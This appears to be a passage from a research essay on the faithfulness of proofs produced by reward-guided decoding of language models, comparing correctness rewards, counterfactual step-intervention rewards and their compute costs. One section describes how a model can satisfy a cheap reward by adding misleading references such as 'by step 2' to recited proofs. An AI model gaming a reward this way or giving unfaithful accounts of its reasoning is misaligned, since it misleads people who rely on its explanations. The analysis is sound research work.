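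A test for proofs could use the dependency graph to find steps that later steps need, such as the line that k(k + 1) is even, and remarks that nothing depends on. It could then delete each kind separately. A useful scorer should lower the proof's score only when a needed step is deleted.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that the reward model's scores did not match the models' ability. Among solutions written without the tool that reached correct final answers, it rated GPT-4.1's at 88.6% and GPT-5-Thinking's at 57.5%, even though GPT-5 had answered 67.5% of the problems correctly and GPT-4.1 only 24.6%. GPT-5's correct answers probably include harder problems, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers cite other work showing that such reward models have trouble with long and complex reasoning, so a search guided by one might favour proofs that look simple.

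### Correct proofs and faithful proofs

Even perfect scores would not make a search favour faithful proofs if the reward is for correctness. Suppose a model recites a remembered proof half the time and works one out the other half. The recited proofs are valid 95% of the time and the others 60% of the time. Among valid proofs, the recited ones make up

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.300) ≈ 61%.

A search that reached its target exactly would return recited proofs 61% of the time, up from 50% without guidance. More candidates or a better process reward model would only bring the search closer to 61%.

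A reward for validity can also reject a faithful account. One problem in *From Proof to Program* asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked cases with a Python script and wrote that the result "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". This may accurately describe why the model gave that answer, though it is not a proof. A reward for the final answer would give the response full marks and a reward for validity would give it none, but neither reward depends on whether the explanation is faithful.

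The most direct remedy is to include a counterfactual test in the reward. The program could edit a step, have the model continue, and multiply the reward for validity by the share of predicted changes that appear. A valid proof with three of the four predicted changes would score 0.75, while one that always returned to the standard text would score 0. None of the search experiments above tested such a reward.

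Another option, which takes less compute, is to reward a proof whose steps depend mainly on their stated supports. A program can measure this dependence without generating new text. Liu and colleagues tried a related reward in training and got modest gains on problems with final answers. A recited proof can also score well on this measure, so this reward would not solve the problem in the example.

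### Which system the proof describes

A faithful rationale reflects what produced the output, which in guided decoding includes the guidance as well as the model. In Drift, one model chooses the label and another writes the reasons. Sequential Monte Carlo separates choosing from writing less sharply because the base model writes every token. The base model could have written each surviving proof alone, and a step intervention can still test whether it uses its own lines. Explaining why one proof survived and others did not also requires accounting for the guidance.

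Suppose a model working alone proves the odd-number theorem by remainders 70% of the time and by writing n = 2k + 1 the other 30%, always correctly. A scorer that also supplies the final reward gives proofs with k a score of 0.9 and proofs by remainders 0.1. The target distribution weights each method by its frequency times its score, which is 0.27 for k and 0.07 for remainders, so 79% of the guided proofs use k. These proofs are a fair guide to what the guided system will do on a similar theorem. They would mislead a reader who plans to use the model without the scorer, because it would then use remainders most of the time.

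The proof does not mention the scorer, just as a chain of thought may leave out a hint that determined its answer. A tester should therefore state which system the proof is supposed to describe. If it is the whole system, a tester who alters the theorem has to rerun the entire search, including scoring and resampling, instead of running the model once.

There are several ways to reduce the problem:

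- **Reward validity alone and use enough candidates.** Valid proofs then keep the relative frequencies they have without guidance. The theory supports this, but Golowich and colleagues measured the distance from the target only for short pieces of writing such as stories.
- **Use best-of-N.** The scorer then intervenes once, after the model has finished every proof, so there is only one selection to explain. Researchers have tested this for accuracy, but the comparisons above did not measure faithfulness.
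- **Publish the search record.** Discarded partial proofs and their scores would let readers see what the scorer removed. None of the search experiments above tested whether such a record helps readers predict the system's behaviour.

Mixing two models' probabilities at every token, as in the logit fusion that Li and colleagues compared with Drift, would make the problem worse. Every token would then depend on both models, so no surviving proof would come from either model alone.

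### The cost of counterfactual scoring

A reward based on step interventions would be expensive. For a finished proof with 20 steps, two alterations of each step and ten reruns of each alteration require

20 × 2 × 10 = 400 continuations.

Each continuation replaces only the text after the altered step, which is 9.5 steps on average. The 400 continuations therefore contain about 3,800 steps, as much text as 190 complete proofs.

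Scoring one candidate takes 400 continuations, so best-of-8 would need 3,200. A search that retested every existing step after each new one would need 4,200 per candidate by the end of the proof, or 134,400 for 32 candidates. Using fewer reruns would make the scores less reliable. With ten reruns, a rate of 50% already has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the program could easily rank two candidates in the wrong order by chance.

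Applying the test only to finished proofs that have passed a validity check would save work. The program could also use the fixed-text measurements to find two steps worth testing. With two alterations of each step and ten reruns of each alteration, the test would then take 40 continuations instead of 400. This combination is a proposal, and the studies of fixed texts did not use their scores to guide a search.

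One could also train a model to predict the results of interventions, much as a process reward model predicts the final reward. The evidence that this would work is mixed. Du and colleagues trained judges to find influential steps by reading, but the judges did poorly on correct solutions. Nikankin and colleagues' classifier, which used the model's internal activations, did better. Both studies used problems with final answers, and their models predicted which steps matter to the outcome rather than whether later steps will change in the way the proof implies.

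### Rewards that a mention can satisfy

A reward that takes little compute may measure something a model can easily write without being faithful, as Drift's score for repeating an inserted word does. For proofs, a program might treat phrases such as "since n is odd" or "by step 2" as signs that a line depends on a hypothesis or an earlier step, but a model can add such phrases to a recited proof without changing anything else.

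Searching over many candidates makes this worse. Suppose 5% of the model's proofs contain misleading references that earn the highest possible score. The chance of drawing at least one such proof is 34% with eight independent candidates and 81% with 32. Best-of-N would then return one of them unless a proof without misleading references scored equally well. A larger search helps when the reward is accurate, but it is also more likely to find cases where the reward is wrong.

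Cheah and colleagues tested a partial remedy on labels. They rewarded a mention of an inserted word only when that word had changed the label, though a mention could still be rewarded without explaining the word's effect. The equivalent for a proof would reward "by step 2" only if changing step 2 leads the model to write something different in that line. A false reference would then get no reward, but the program would again have to rerun the model.

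The reward should also differ from the test that evaluates the result. A developer could select proofs by editing their steps, for example by changing n = 2k + 1 to n = 2k − 1, and then evaluate the guided system with theorem alterations not used in the selection. Hase and Potts found that training on one kind of changed question did not help with another, so the score on the separate test may not improve. If the score rose only on the edits used for selection, the search would probably have found proofs that suit those edits.
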